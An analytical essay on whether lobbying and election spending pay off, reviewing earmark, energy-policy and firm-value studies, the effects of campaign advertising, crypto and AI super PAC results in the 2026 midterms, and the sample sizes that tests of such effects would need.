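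That is too large to be the effect of lobbying. For a company with $100 million in profit and a $1 million lobbying budget, an extra $10,000 would save between $500,000 and $1.6 million a year in tax. If the effect continued at that pace, raising the budget by a third would cut the company's tax rate by 16 to 53 points, when the federal rate was 35%. Measuring tax a year after the lobbying doesn't solve the selection problem either. A company that plans to build wind farms has a reason to lobby to keep the wind power tax credit, and its tax rate will fall when it claims the credit, whether or not its lobbying mattered.

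### Earmarks

Earmarks, which are clauses in spending bills that direct money to a particular project, are much easier to study because each has a dollar value and a named recipient. Universities make especially good subjects because most are non-profits and cannot legally run a PAC, so researchers don't have to separate the effect of lobbying from that of contributions. Academic earmarks grew from less than $17 million in 1980 to nearly $1.7 billion in 2001, after a few lobbying firms made a business of obtaining them.

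de Figueiredo and Silverman (2002), in *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying*, found that the return depended on who represented the university. Where its senator or representative did not sit on an appropriations committee, which writes the spending bills, the average return was close to zero. With a senator on the committee, most of their estimates were between $11 and $17 per dollar. With a House member on it, their main estimates were $20 to $36. Most universities with a legislator on a committee did not lobby at all.

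The published version of *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Silverman, 2006) reported that 10% more lobbying brought 2.8% more earmark money to universities with a House committee member and 3.5% more to those with a senator on the committee. Because earmarks grow more slowly than lobbying, the next dollar earns much less than the average dollar. In the earlier version, de Figueiredo and Silverman could not reject the possibility that lobbying universities with committee representation were already spending the right amount, with their last dollar bringing in about one dollar.

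These estimates deserve more weight than the tax studies because they use instrumental variables and have a clear outcome, but they may still be too high. Kang, whose own study comes next, objects that the method assumes that a university that doesn't lobby would receive no earmarks, and that it ignores competition between universities for the same money. Committee members do send extra money to universities back home, on the order of $100,000 each, apart from any effect of lobbying.

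Local governments also lobbied for earmarks, which Congress banned in 2011. In 2006 the New York Times calculated an average return of $18.41 per dollar for 44 local governments that used the same lobbying firm. One of them, Treasure Island in Florida, was represented by the chair of the House Appropriations Committee. It paid the firm $5,000 a month and received more than $1.5 million for sewers and other public works.

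*The Returns to Lobbying*, a study of local governments across the country, uses house prices as the instrument. When prices fell in the late 2000s, towns and counties that expected to lose property tax revenue lobbied more. The study found no evidence that lobbying increased earmarks overall, although among governments that received an earmark, those that lobbied got larger ones. Comparing only winners reintroduces selection bias, because the winners that lobbied may have had bigger projects to begin with. House prices are also an imperfect instrument, because the places where they collapsed were often hit hardest by the recession, which may have given Congress other reasons to help them.

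An earlier version, the Institute for the Study of Free Enterprise's *The Returns to Lobbying*, gives dollar figures. Governments that lobbied received about $5 more for each extra dollar they spent on lobbying. But when an average government spent 1% more, or $1,527, its chance of getting an earmark rose by an amount worth only about $964, or 63 cents per extra dollar.

### Kang's model of energy legislation

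Most bills have no stated dollar value, and companies don't report how much they spend lobbying on each one. *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) addresses both problems with a structural model of energy lobbying in the 2007–2008 Congress.

Kang followed individual policies instead of bills. For example, one energy bill would have extended a tax credit for solar power. The bill died, but Congress put the extension into the 2008 financial bailout, which became law. A researcher counting bills would have recorded a defeat for the solar lobby. Kang used text-matching software to trace 538 policies through 445 bills, and 45 of the policies (8.4%) became law.

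Kang then sorted the biggest energy lobbying organizations into four coalitions: coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables. Policies that all four lobbied on passed 22.9% of the time, compared with 0.6% for other policies. As in the invented legislature in the first section, much of that gap could exist even if lobbying did nothing.

In the model, each policy has some initial chance of passing without lobbying. That chance depends on things Kang can see, such as polls and the type of policy, and on things that only the coalitions know. Each coalition also knows what the policy is worth to it. It decides whether to lobby, which costs at least $5,000, and then how much to spend. The chance of passing becomes:

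chance = (initial chance + S) ÷ (1 + S + O)

S stands for the supporters' lobbying and O for the opponents'. Each coalition's contribution to S or O is proportional to its spending raised to the power 0.29, so doubling its spending increases that contribution by only about 22%.

Kang's crucial assumption is that each coalition spends until its next dollar brings exactly one more dollar of expected gain. The data cover which policies passed, which ones each coalition lobbied on, and roughly how much it spent on energy lobbying in total. Given this spending rule, Kang searched for the policy values, initial chances of passing and lobbying effects that best reproduced those facts. Under that assumption, coalitions that lobby on hundreds of policies but spend little on each must be buying very small changes in the odds of very valuable outcomes.

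Kang estimated that lobbying changed a policy's chance of passing by 0.05 percentage points on average, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.42. The average policy was worth between $522 million and $824 million to a coalition, depending on the industry. Kang partly checked these values against 27 policies that authorized specific sums of federal money, mostly for renewable energy. Those sums averaged $736 million, compared with the model's estimate of $770 million for policies directly affecting renewables. The estimated average net return on lobbying was 137% to 152%, or about $1.40 to $1.50 of profit per dollar spent.

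Kang estimates that $3 million of lobbying by a coalition would lower a policy's chance of passing by 1.2 points if the policy were otherwise certain to pass and nobody else lobbied. The interval for that estimate includes zero. For a lone supporter of a policy with no other chance of passing, the same $3 million adds only 0.05 points. People who cite the study often repeat the 1.2-point estimate. On a policy worth $500 million, that change would be worth $6 million, a profit of a dollar on each dollar spent, but only under the conditions of the first case. The table gives Kang's estimates for both cases and what they would be worth on a policy valued at $800 million.

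| Spending | Supporter's effect on the chance of passing | Expected gain | Opponent's effect on the chance of passing | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | +0.005 points | $40,000 | −0.12 points | $960,000 |
| $66,000 | +0.017 points | $136,000 | −0.40 points | $3.2 million |
| $3 million | +0.050 points | $400,000 | −1.19 points | $9.5 million |

A supporter who spent $3 million would lose 87 cents of every dollar. Coalitions spent much less. The coal coalition spent an average of $291,588 on each policy it lobbied on, and the average policy was worth $802 million. To earn its reported 146% return, the coalition would have to gain about $720,000 per policy by changing the odds by 0.09 percentage points. That is within the range of the small effects Kang found for supporters and opponents, so the published figures are consistent with one another.

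They are less independent than they look, though. In the model, a lone supporter of an $800 million policy with no other chance of passing should spend about $31,000 on lobbying for an expected gain of about $106,000, or roughly $3.50 per dollar. A policy worth ten times as much would justify a larger budget but give almost the same ratio, which depends on the 0.29 exponent and on the assumption that the coalition stops spending at the right point. Startup costs and other coalitions' reactions probably account for most of the difference between this ratio and the published returns. The model can't show lobbying losing money on average, because it assumes that coalitions lobby only when they expect to come out ahead. If companies in fact lobby out of habit, or because their lobbyists persuade them to, the true return could be negative and the model would still show a profit.

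The small effect on legislation is better supported than the finding that opponents get far more for their money. When Kang varied the main assumptions, the average effect stayed between 0.01 and 0.34 points, while the returns for individual coalitions ranged from 58% to 237%. The finding about opponents disappeared when Kang used a different formula for how lobbying affects the odds. There are other reasons to expect it, though, since a policy has to get through committees, two chambers and the president, and opponents need to stop it only once. A team led by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner followed 98 policy issues from 1999 to 2002 and also found that lobbying had little effect on outcomes, and that money gave a modest advantage, mostly to groups defending the existing policy.

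The model fits poorly for policies that nobody lobbied on. It predicts that 5.4% of them would pass, but none of the 78 did. If the prediction were right, the chance of that would be about 1 in 75. Either the coalitions are better at avoiding policies that won't pass than the model assumes, or lobbying has a larger effect than it estimates. Kang also studies only policies introduced in Congress, so the estimates leave out the effect of lobbying that gets an idea written into a bill or keeps it from being introduced.

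If Kang's assumption about spending were exactly right, an AI planner with the same information as the coalitions could not improve on their budgets, because every coalition would already have stopped spending at the point where another dollar would return only a dollar.

### Sales and company value

Other researchers study company performance instead of legislation, asking whether companies that lobby more do better. Huneeus and Kim (2018), in *The Effects of Firms' Lobbying on Resource Misallocation*, found that 10% more lobbying raises a company's revenue by 3%. Their instrument is changes in the membership of congressional committees, over which companies have little influence. Lobbying becomes more valuable to a company when a politician whose district is near its headquarters joins a committee that matters to it.

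Suppose a company has $1 billion in sales, a 10% profit margin and a $1 million lobbying budget. Spending another $100,000 on lobbying would bring in $30 million more in sales and $3 million more in profit. That is a marginal return of $30 per dollar, far above the $1 that Kang assumes. If the estimate is right, companies are passing up a very profitable investment.

There is reason to doubt Huneeus and Kim's estimate with the instrument, which is about ten times as large as the one from a simple comparison of companies. Bigger companies lobby more, so the simple comparison should already be too high. The instrument may be picking up favors that committee members do for local employers whether or not those employers lobby, like the extra earmarks that appropriators send to universities in their districts.

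Andrieu and Cutinelli-Rendina (2026), in *Long-Term Political Connections and the Returns to Corporate Lobbying*, tested for this. They also used committee changes, but linked companies to legislators through long-standing campaign contributions instead of geography. When a legislator moved to a new committee, connected companies that did not lobby saw no effect, which suggests that the others benefited through lobbying. Among listed US companies between 2000 and 2016, they found that 10% more lobbying raised sales by about 1.1% and investment by 1.4%. For the invented company, that is still $11 of profit for an extra dollar. However, companies that don't lobby may have nothing to gain from any committee, in which case they would show no effect even if committee members were helping other companies directly.

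A company can also gain sales at a competitor's expense, so if every company in an industry lobbied 10% more, they could not all expect to gain 3% in revenue. Huneeus and Kim estimate that lobbying lowers productivity across the US economy by 22%, because it shifts resources toward companies that are good at getting favorable policies, though the exact number depends heavily on their model.

In contrast, *Is Lobbying Valuable?* (Lee and Lincoln, 2020) found a negative relationship between lobbying and company value, based on share prices. The relationship held in simple comparisons, in comparisons of each company with itself over time, and with a method designed to separate the effect of lobbying from other differences between companies that lobby and those that don't. Managers may lobby for things that don't benefit shareholders. Companies may also lobby more when new regulation threatens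 them, and the threat itself would lower their value in ways that no control fully captures.

Grotteria offers another explanation in *Follow the Money*. Shares in companies that lobby heavily earn 6% to 8% a year more than others, which Grotteria interprets as compensation for political risk. A company that depends on government contracts can lose them to a better-connected rival, so investors pay less for its shares and get a higher return later. The same kind of risk could explain the high stock returns that Cooper and colleagues found for companies that back many candidates.

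### Who gets the returns

Few companies lobby. Huneeus and Kim find that 766 of 7,646 listed companies lobbied in 2017, and that about 12% do in an average year. Spending is concentrated even among companies that lobby. In Kang's data, the top tenth of energy companies and trade associations accounted for 76% of the spending. The median organization spent $160,000 over two years, while the average was more than $1 million.

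Cities and counties show the same pattern. Local governments lobbied in only 19% of county areas between 2001 and 2014, according to the Institute for the Study of Free Enterprise, but a county that lobbied one year had an 82% chance of lobbying again the next. The institute suspects that the first years of lobbying cost a lot and produce little. An article in Governing reports that cities get more money from their state governments once they start lobbying, and that the gains vary with residents' income.

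These patterns make it risky to apply an average return to another organization. The estimates come mostly from organizations that already lobby and have people who know which official to call. An organization without those contacts might spend the same amount and get nothing, as most universities outside the appropriators' districts seem to have done. If returns fall as quickly as Kang's exponent implies, a large established lobby may earn a good average return while losing money on its last million dollars.

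Some of this variation is visible before anyone spends money. Committee assignments are public, and in the university study, whether the return was near zero or above $10 per dollar depended on them.

### Information or favors

Economists explain lobbying in two main ways. In one, interest groups offer politicians something valuable, such as campaign money, in return for favorable decisions. In the other, lobbyists supply information. A legislator voting on mercury limits for power plants may not know what the limits would cost or how many jobs in the district depend on the plants, but the industry does. In this second account, lobbying money pays for research, staff and credible messengers.

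Kang's model is consistent with either explanation, and the size of a return doesn't show which is right. Chen and colleagues suggest a version in which the spending itself informs busy legislators, as a costly signal of how much an issue matters to the company.

The university results fit the information account fairly well. Members of the appropriations committees want to send money home because it wins votes, and de Figueiredo and Silverman suggest that they rely on constituents to tell them which projects to fund. A senator on the committee already has a reason to help a university in the state, so the university needs to present a specific proposal before Congress writes the spending bills, and hiring a lobbyist helps it do that. The same proposal would be of little use to a senator who couldn't fund it.

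Other evidence suggests that lobbyists also sell relationships. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, whose 2012 study Kang cites, followed former Senate staff members who became lobbyists. When the senator they had worked for left office, the lobbyists' revenue fell by 24%. They still knew as much about energy law or the tax code, so clients must have been paying partly for their connection to that senator. That connection may have given them credibility as well as access, because a legislator with no time to check a claim may reasonably rely on a former aide to say whether it is true.

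## Election spending and who wins seats

A super PAC's return from trying to change policy depends on how well it turns money into seats and seats into policy. Suppose a law would be worth $10 billion to an industry, and $10 million of advertising raises a friendly Senate candidate's chance of winning by 4 percentage points. If having that senator in office raises the law's chance of passing by 2 points, the advertising raises it by 4% of 2 points, or 0.08 points. That is worth $8 million, so the industry loses 20 cents per dollar spent. If the Senate is so evenly split that one seat raises the law's chance by 20 points, the same advertising is worth $80 million, a profit of $7 per dollar spent.

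For decades, researchers have studied how money affects votes, but they have rarely measured how the winner of a seat affects policy. Congress votes on a given bill with one set of members, and nobody can see what it would have done with another. A new senator can also give their party a majority or a committee chair, so it is hard to separate the effect of electing a friend of an industry from the effect of electing a Republican or a Democrat. The share-price study by Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch covered both stages at once by estimating what a narrow win was worth to companies that had backed the winner, but it was too imprecise to show whether the money paid off.

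Super PACs weaken the link further because their ads often leave out the policy they care about. Semafor's *The year tech started losing* notes that the crypto industry has spent tens of millions of dollars to elect a friendly Congress, on ads that don't try to persuade voters to support crypto. A senator who wins with the help of such ads has no reason to think voters want a crypto law.

### What advertising does to votes

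Campaigns for federal office and governor spent more than $5 billion on television and radio ads in the 2024 cycle and another $1.3 billion on Google and Meta ads, according to *Causal Inference with Video Features as Treatments* (2026). The best experiments suggest that much of what campaigns do to persuade people has almost no effect.

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 earlier studies of mail, phone calls, canvassing and ads, most of them randomized. They also ran nine new studies with Working America, a canvassing organization tied to the AFL-CIO. In the earlier studies, contact in the last two months of a general election raised a candidate's support by 0.13 percentage points on average, with a confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. Their best guess is that a campaign persuades about one in 800 of the voters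 it contacts, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading of the data.

Campaigns can easily misread their own tests because early persuasion fades. In late August 2016, Working America's canvassers raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio by about 6 points among the people they spoke to. That gain had disappeared by election day, and the same approach had no detectable effect on the Senate race when canvassers used it in the final weeks.

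Persuasion works better where voters can't use party labels to choose. In 23 estimates from ballot measures, campaign contact moved the vote by 3.2 points on average. In a Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, Working America's canvass raised its candidate's support by about 11 points a week later. The average for primaries is 4.5 points, but it is too uncertain to budget on because it comes from only seven estimates, with an interval from −1.4 to 10.4. In *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, a summary for campaigns, Kalla and Broockman suggest that advocacy groups may get more for their money in primaries and ballot measures.

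These experiments provide little evidence about television ads, which receive the largest share of campaign money. Only two of the estimates from the last two months of a general election are for television ads, and their intervals are about 3.5 and 7 points wide.

For *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran 59 randomized experiments on 49 professionally made ads, with 34,000 participants, during the 2016 presidential campaign. The effects were small regardless of the ad's sponsor, its content or the party the viewer preferred. (*Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects eight numbers, none of which changes a conclusion.) Coppock argued in *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), a Yale news release, that effects of this size could still decide a close election. They could do so only if they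 lasted until people voted, which the field experiments give reason to doubt.

Online ads seem to have even less effect. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) cites research from the 2020 campaign in which people who saw about 140 ads on Facebook or Instagram, mostly from their own side, barely changed their political attitudes.

The most useful evidence on television comes from *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022), which covers more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018. Campaigns buy ads for whole television markets, each made up of many counties, so two similar neighboring counties on either side of a market's border can see different numbers of ads. For example, Indiana and Cambria counties in Pennsylvania are both largely rural, and both gave Mitt Romney about 58% of the vote in 2012, but Indiana gets its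 television from Pittsburgh and Cambria from Johnstown and Altoona. Sides and colleagues compared how the vote changed in hundreds of such pairs.

Their results show how much selection can inflate an estimate. In a simple comparison that adjusted only for the election year, a presidential candidate who aired 100 more ads than the opponent gained 0.158 points of the vote. Comparing border counties gave a gain of 0.018 points, about a ninth as much. Campaigns advertise more in places where they are already strong, so the simple comparison counts that strength as an effect of the ads.

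| Office | Gain in vote share from 100 more ads than the opponent | Gain from swinging from a very large ad disadvantage to a very large advantage |
|---|---|---|
| President | 0.018 points | 0.5 points |
| US Senate | 0.038 | 1.0 |
| Governor | 0.055 | 1.35 |
| US House | 0.084 | 0.9 |
| State attorney general | 0.192 | 1.6 |
| State treasurer | 0.352 | 1.5 |

Ads have larger effects in races for lower offices, probably because voters know less about the candidates. In the surveys that Sides and colleagues used, 15% of people could not place the presidential candidates on a scale from liberal to conservative, and 47% could not place the House candidates. Sides and colleagues found little sign that ads work by bringing more of one party's supporters to the polls.

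These results are consistent with the field experiments. In a Senate race, the swing in the last column is about 2,600 ads and moves the vote by one point. An experiment with an interval 3.5 points wide would usually fail to detect an effect of that size. Thousands of unanswered television ads probably have a small effect, even though sending a voter one more mailing probably has none.

### What a vote costs

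Sides and colleagues estimate that television advertising costs about $365 per vote in a presidential election, $200 in a Senate race and $125 in a race for governor, at 2016 prices. These figures are rough. In an earlier study of presidential elections, which Sides and colleagues cite, Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti estimated $170 per vote at 2008 prices, less than half the $365 estimate.

At $200 a vote, a $2 million advertising advantage in a Senate race brings in 10,000 votes. If the ads persuade people to switch sides, the opponent also loses those votes, so the margin could move by as much as 20,000.

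Those votes matter only if the race is close. Suppose 4 million people vote in the state, so 10,000 votes are a quarter of a percentage point, and forecasts of the candidate's share are typically off by 2.5 points. The value of the same $2 million then depends almost entirely on how close forecasters expect the race to be.

| Candidate's expected share of the vote | Chance of winning without the ads | Chance with them | Cost of each extra percentage point |
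|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 54.0% | $0.5 million |
| 53% | 88.5% | 90.3% | $1.1 million |
| 55% | 97.7% | 98.2% | $4 million |
| 60% | 99.997% | 99.998% | about $1.8 billion |

Elections are therefore an unusual case in which forecasting who will win provides much of what is needed to forecast the effect of spending. But public race ratings already separate the top row from the bottom row.

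The cost per vote is also unreliable for very large sums. In the 2026 special election for the Senate in Ohio, crypto groups spent $64 million against the Democrat, Sherrod Brown, and for the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted. At $200 a vote, that would buy 320,000 votes, or 8 points in a state where about 4 million people vote. The data don't support an effect that large, since the extreme swing in Senate advertising moved the vote by one point. Sides and colleagues found diminishing returns only at very high volumes of advertising, but Ohio's Senate race was one of the most expensive in history.

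Their figure also applies only to an advantage over the opponent, and opponents usually respond with their own spending. Super PACs get fewer ads for their money, because federal law entitles candidates, but not outside groups, to a station's lowest rates in the last 60 days before a general election. The $200 figure is a reasonable guide to an early $2 million in a race that both sides have neglected, but it is of very little use to a donor considering the sixtieth million in Ohio.

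### The crypto industry's record in 2026

Fairshake is a network of super PACs backed mainly by the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. After the midterms, a spokesman told an industry newsletter that Fairshake had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. Molly White, a writer critical of the industry, counts the races differently in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). She found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favorite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. In *Election results*, White counts a race as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or only leaning toward one side. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to races its side lost.

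A super PAC's win rate doesn't measure the return on its spending, because it leaves out what would have happened without the money. Suppose Fairshake's spending had no effect, each of the 74 favorites had a 97% chance of winning anyway, and the 18 competitive races were coin tosses. Fairshake would still expect to win about 81 of the 92 races, or 88%. By White's count it won 84, and luck could easily account for the other three. A super PAC can raise its win rate by backing more candidates in safe seats. White found the same pattern in 2024, when Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to Coinbase, endorsed 39 candidates, 27 of whom had at least a 90% chance of winning.

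The 18 competitive races are also inconclusive. Ten wins out of 18 is 56%, with a confidence interval from about 31% to 78%, which is consistent with the spending having no effect, helping a great deal, or hurting. If Fairshake's ads raised the chance of winning a toss-up by 4 points, as in the table above, a researcher would need roughly 1,200 such races to detect the effect from wins and losses alone.

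Ohio shows how hard it is to judge the effect of spending from a single election. Crypto groups spent heavily against Brown in 2024, and when he lost, Fairshake said this was "thanks to our efforts". In 2026 they spent $64 million trying to defeat him again, but he won. National politics probably mattered more than the ads in both years, since Brown shared the ballot in 2024 with Donald Trump, who carried Ohio easily, and Democrats won across the country in 2026. The money may still have had an effect in 2026, because Husted might have lost by more without it, but a narrower defeat would not have benefited the donors.

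Fairshake also favored Republicans in a good year for Democrats. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the network spent about $75 million supporting Republicans, $30 million supporting Democrats and $36 million opposing Democrats. It lost three of its four competitive general elections, including that of Bryan Steil, the Wisconsin Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets. Its one win was in Nebraska, where it spent $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, the independent challenging Senator Pete Ricketts. In *Crypto's midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (Lang and Price, 2026), a Fairshake spokesman takes pride in having helped Ricketts, but it is unclear whether Ricketts would have won without the ads. The day after the election, Lang and Price counted three wins among the six House candidates on whom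 Fairshake had spent at least $1 million.

Crypto groups did better in primaries. They spent $48.5 million on competitive ones, and $30.8 million of it backed winners. Kalla and Broockman's findings would predict this, since primary voters can't choose by party. But the groups chose which primaries to enter, so this success rate has the same selection problem as the others. One of their failures was the $10.3 million they spent trying to stop Juliana Stratton in the Democratic Senate primary in Illinois.

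### The AI industry's super PACs

The AI industry spent less, and its super PACs opposed each other. They spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic.

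The biggest contest between the two networks, Public First and Leading the Future, was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote a state law on AI safety and ran in the Democratic primary for the 12th House District. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counts $21.3 million spent by the networks for and against him, out of $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. Stan gives a higher total, with about $15 million from Public First in support and more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future in opposition. Bores lost, although Public First had spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future.

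Leading the Future got the election result it wanted, but it may have gained little in policy. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so he may vote on AI laws much as Bores would have. If so, the $8.1 million at best changed who holds the seat. Bores credited the money with drawing more attention to AI as a political issue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an interview with The Intercept.

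Both networks were more cautious in the general election. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Campaign-finance observers attributed this to public hostility toward the industry. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its largest expenditure in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost.

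Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its own record is mixed. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Public First spent $600,000 against a Colorado congressman who lost his seat, but also $960,000 in an Alabama primary on a Republican who lost in November. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. All of these judgments rest on wins and losses in a handful of races, in a year when most close races went to Democrats.

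### Spending as a threat

Supporters of this spending can reply that its main purpose was always to influence legislators rather than to win seats. Sledge describes the strategy that Fairshake pioneered in 2024 and the AI groups copied, which is to build a very large fund, spend it against candidates who oppose the industry, and reward allies in both parties. Legislators who see a colleague lose may then vote more carefully, even if the industry never spends money on their own races. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said after the 2024 election that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

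Election spending can gain more votes by deterring other legislators than by changing who wins the seat. Suppose $10 million in a close Senate race makes an ally 10 percentage points more likely to win, and the ally would vote for the industry's bill while the opponent would vote against it. On average, the spending adds 0.1 votes for the bill. If it also makes 20 other senators 2 points more likely to support the bill, because they fear the industry will spend against them too, it adds another 0.4 votes, four times as many as it gained from the race itself.

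Deterrence would also explain some spending that looks wasteful. Money for an ally in a safe seat can't change the result, but it shows other legislators that the industry supports its allies. Even an inflated win rate could be useful if legislators believe it. The threat can also work when spending has only a small effect on elections, because a legislator's career is at stake. A senator might well give up a vote on an obscure financial bill to avoid a 4-point rise in the risk of losing office.

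The record since 2024 fits this account only in part. After that election, Congress passed a law to promote stablecoins, crypto tokens tied to the dollar, with votes from both parties. But the industry had also grown close to President Trump, whose party controlled both chambers, so the law might have passed without any threat. In September 2026, Democratic opposition blocked the industry's most important bill, the Clarity Act, in the Senate. The crypto groups had raised about $260 million by the midterms and were already spending it, so any threat should have existed by then. Perhaps more Democrats would have opposed the bill without that threat, but nobody has shown this.

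White argues that Fairshake has lost much of its leverage because lawmakers have less reason to fear it after Brown's return. The day after the election, Fairshake's spokesman was still trying to deter them, telling new and current members that they could "protect consumers and American jobs or fight progress".

Researchers could test the idea by comparing senators at different points in their six-year terms, since about a third of Senate seats are up every two years. After Brown's defeat in 2024, senators who had to run in 2026 had more to fear than those who would not run again until 2030. If the threat works, the first group should have moved further toward the industry's position on crypto bills than otherwise similar senators in the second. A fair test would also check votes on financial bills that no super PAC cared about, because senators near an election become more cautious about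 everything. Brown's victory in 2026 provides a second test. Senators who run in 2028 should now become less friendly to the industry, relative to their colleagues.

Members who announce their retirement offer another comparison, since they no longer have an election to lose. If fear was influencing their votes on crypto, those votes should change after the announcement. The strongest evidence would come from a super PAC that chose at random which wavering legislators to warn, as CREDO Action randomized which of its emails mentioned donors, but the group would have little reason to publish the results.

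Any of these tests would rely on few votes. Congressional leaders also tend to keep a bill off the floor when they expect it to fail, so a threat that worked by changing which bills reach a vote would not appear in the roll calls.

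## Why the estimates are so imprecise

An experiment in which a coin toss decided which bills companies could lobby on would solve the selection problem, but it probably still wouldn't show whether lobbying pays. The results would be noisy, because one set of bills can do better than another by chance. Unlike selection bias, noise shrinks as researchers add cases, but Congress doesn't consider enough bills for it to shrink much.

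### How many bills a test would need

If a policy is worth $500 million to a company and lobbying for it costs $3 million, the company breaks even when lobbying raises the policy's chance of passing by 0.6 percentage points. If lobbying raises the chance by 1.2 points, the company doubles its money, which is a return of 1.

Now suppose the experiment has two groups of n bills, each bill has a chance p of passing without lobbying, and lobbying adds d to that chance. Even if lobbying did nothing, the two groups' pass rates would differ a little by luck. The typical size of that difference, called the standard error, is the square root of 2p(1 − p) ÷ n. Researchers usually want 80% power, an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. That requires a true effect 2.8 standard errors from zero, as Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, explain. Setting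 d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives:

n = 2p(1 − p) × (2.8 ÷ d)²

If 10% of bills pass without lobbying, detecting a 1.2-point effect takes about 9,800 bills in each group. Detecting a 0.6-point effect takes about 39,000, because halving the effect quadruples the number of bills needed.

Congress doesn't produce enough bills to test for small lobbying effects. *Lobbying Externalities and Competition* (Neretina, 2019) counted 18,564 bills on which listed companies lobbied between 1999 and 2016. The test for a 1.2-point effect needs 19,600 bills, and the test for a 0.6-point effect would take about 76 years at the same rate. Lobbying on half of the 19,600 bills at $3 million each would also cost $29 billion, more than five years of all federal lobbying at the 2025 level.

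The real base rate is 4.25%, not 10%, since 789 of Neretina's bills became law, or about 90 per Congress. The pass rate varies less by chance when passage is rare, so detecting a 0.6-point difference at 4.25% takes about 17,700 bills in each group, or 34 years of legislation in total. But the formula assumes that each bill's outcome is independent, and congressional leaders often pass or drop related bills together, so the number needed would be higher.

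Researchers can't learn much from how close the other bills came to becoming law, either. Only 12% passed even one chamber, and 0.29% lost a vote. Nearly all the rest expired when the Congress ended, and an expired bill might have been one senator short of passing or had no chance.

Better forecasts of which bills will pass would help a little. In the hypothetical legislature of the first section, 10% of bills were live and passed 40% of the time, while the rest passed 2% of the time. A researcher who knew exactly which bills were live could compare bills with similar chances of passing, and would need about 24% fewer bills for the same precision. The saving is small because the outcome of a live bill is still very uncertain.

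The table uses the 10% base rate to show how the requirement changes with the stakes.

| Cost of lobbying | Value of the policy | Effect needed to break even | Bills needed in each group to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $20 million | 2.5 points | 2,300 |
| $3 million | $500 million | 0.6 points | 39,000 |
| $3 million | $5 billion | 0.06 points | 3.9 million |

The number of bills needed to tell whether political spending pays off rises with the square of the ratio of value to cost, so spending a little to win a lot is the hardest to evaluate. The 7,015 China tariff requests, some of the best data in the field, are enough to detect an effect of about 2.4 percentage points. But a company that gave $15,000 and stood to gain $5 million from an exemption would break even if the money raised its chance of approval by 0.3 points.

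These tests also only show whether an effect differs from zero, and a company whose spending has zero effect loses all the money. To know whether it made a profit, the company has to compare the effect with the break-even point. Distinguishing an effect of 1.2 points, which doubles the money, from one of 0.6 points, which only returns it, again takes about 39,000 bills in each group.

### A few large payoffs

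In these calculations every bill in a test is worth the same. In practice a few policies are worth far more than the rest, which makes the average return even harder to estimate. Suppose a company runs 100 lobbying campaigns that cost $1 million each, and each has a 1% chance of winning a $300 million prize that the company would not otherwise get. The expected gain is $3 million per campaign, so the true return is 2. But there is a 37% chance that no campaign succeeds and the company loses everything it spent. There is a 37% chance that exactly one succeeds, for a return of 2, and a 26% chance that two or more do, for a return of at least 5. A researcher who studied this company could easily conclude that lobbying is worthless, or one of the best investments available.

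Real payoffs seem to be about as uneven. In *Mitigating Policy Uncertainty*, Buzard, Canen and Saiegh fitted a model to the lobbying budgets of about 700 listed companies in 2020. They estimated that a company one standard deviation above otherwise similar companies in its capacity to benefit from lobbying would gain about five times as much as a typical one, and a company two standard deviations above would gain about 25 times as much. The exact multiples are uncertain because they assumed the general shape of the distribution of this capacity. But only 32% of the companies lobbied at all, which fits the idea that most have little to gain.

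An average over such payoffs depends heavily on whether the sample happens to include a very large one. A study that covers the 2004 tax holiday will find enormous returns, and one that starts in 2005 may find none. Researchers often trim extreme values or use logarithms to make the estimate steadier, but they are then estimating the return on a typical campaign rather than the average return, and in the example above the typical campaign loses all its money.

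### What the records leave out

Researchers also have to guess how much companies spend on each bill, because lobbying reports cover a whole quarter and don't divide the money among the bills they list. In early 2016, for example, General Electric paid one lobbying firm $50,000 to work on two energy bills. Neretina assigned $25,000 to each, though the real split could have been $45,000 to $5,000. Companies in the sample typically lobbied on about 21 bills per Congress, so most of the spending figures for individual bills are guesses. Splitting the money equally discards the most useful comparison, between bills on which the same company spent a lot and bills on which it spent little.

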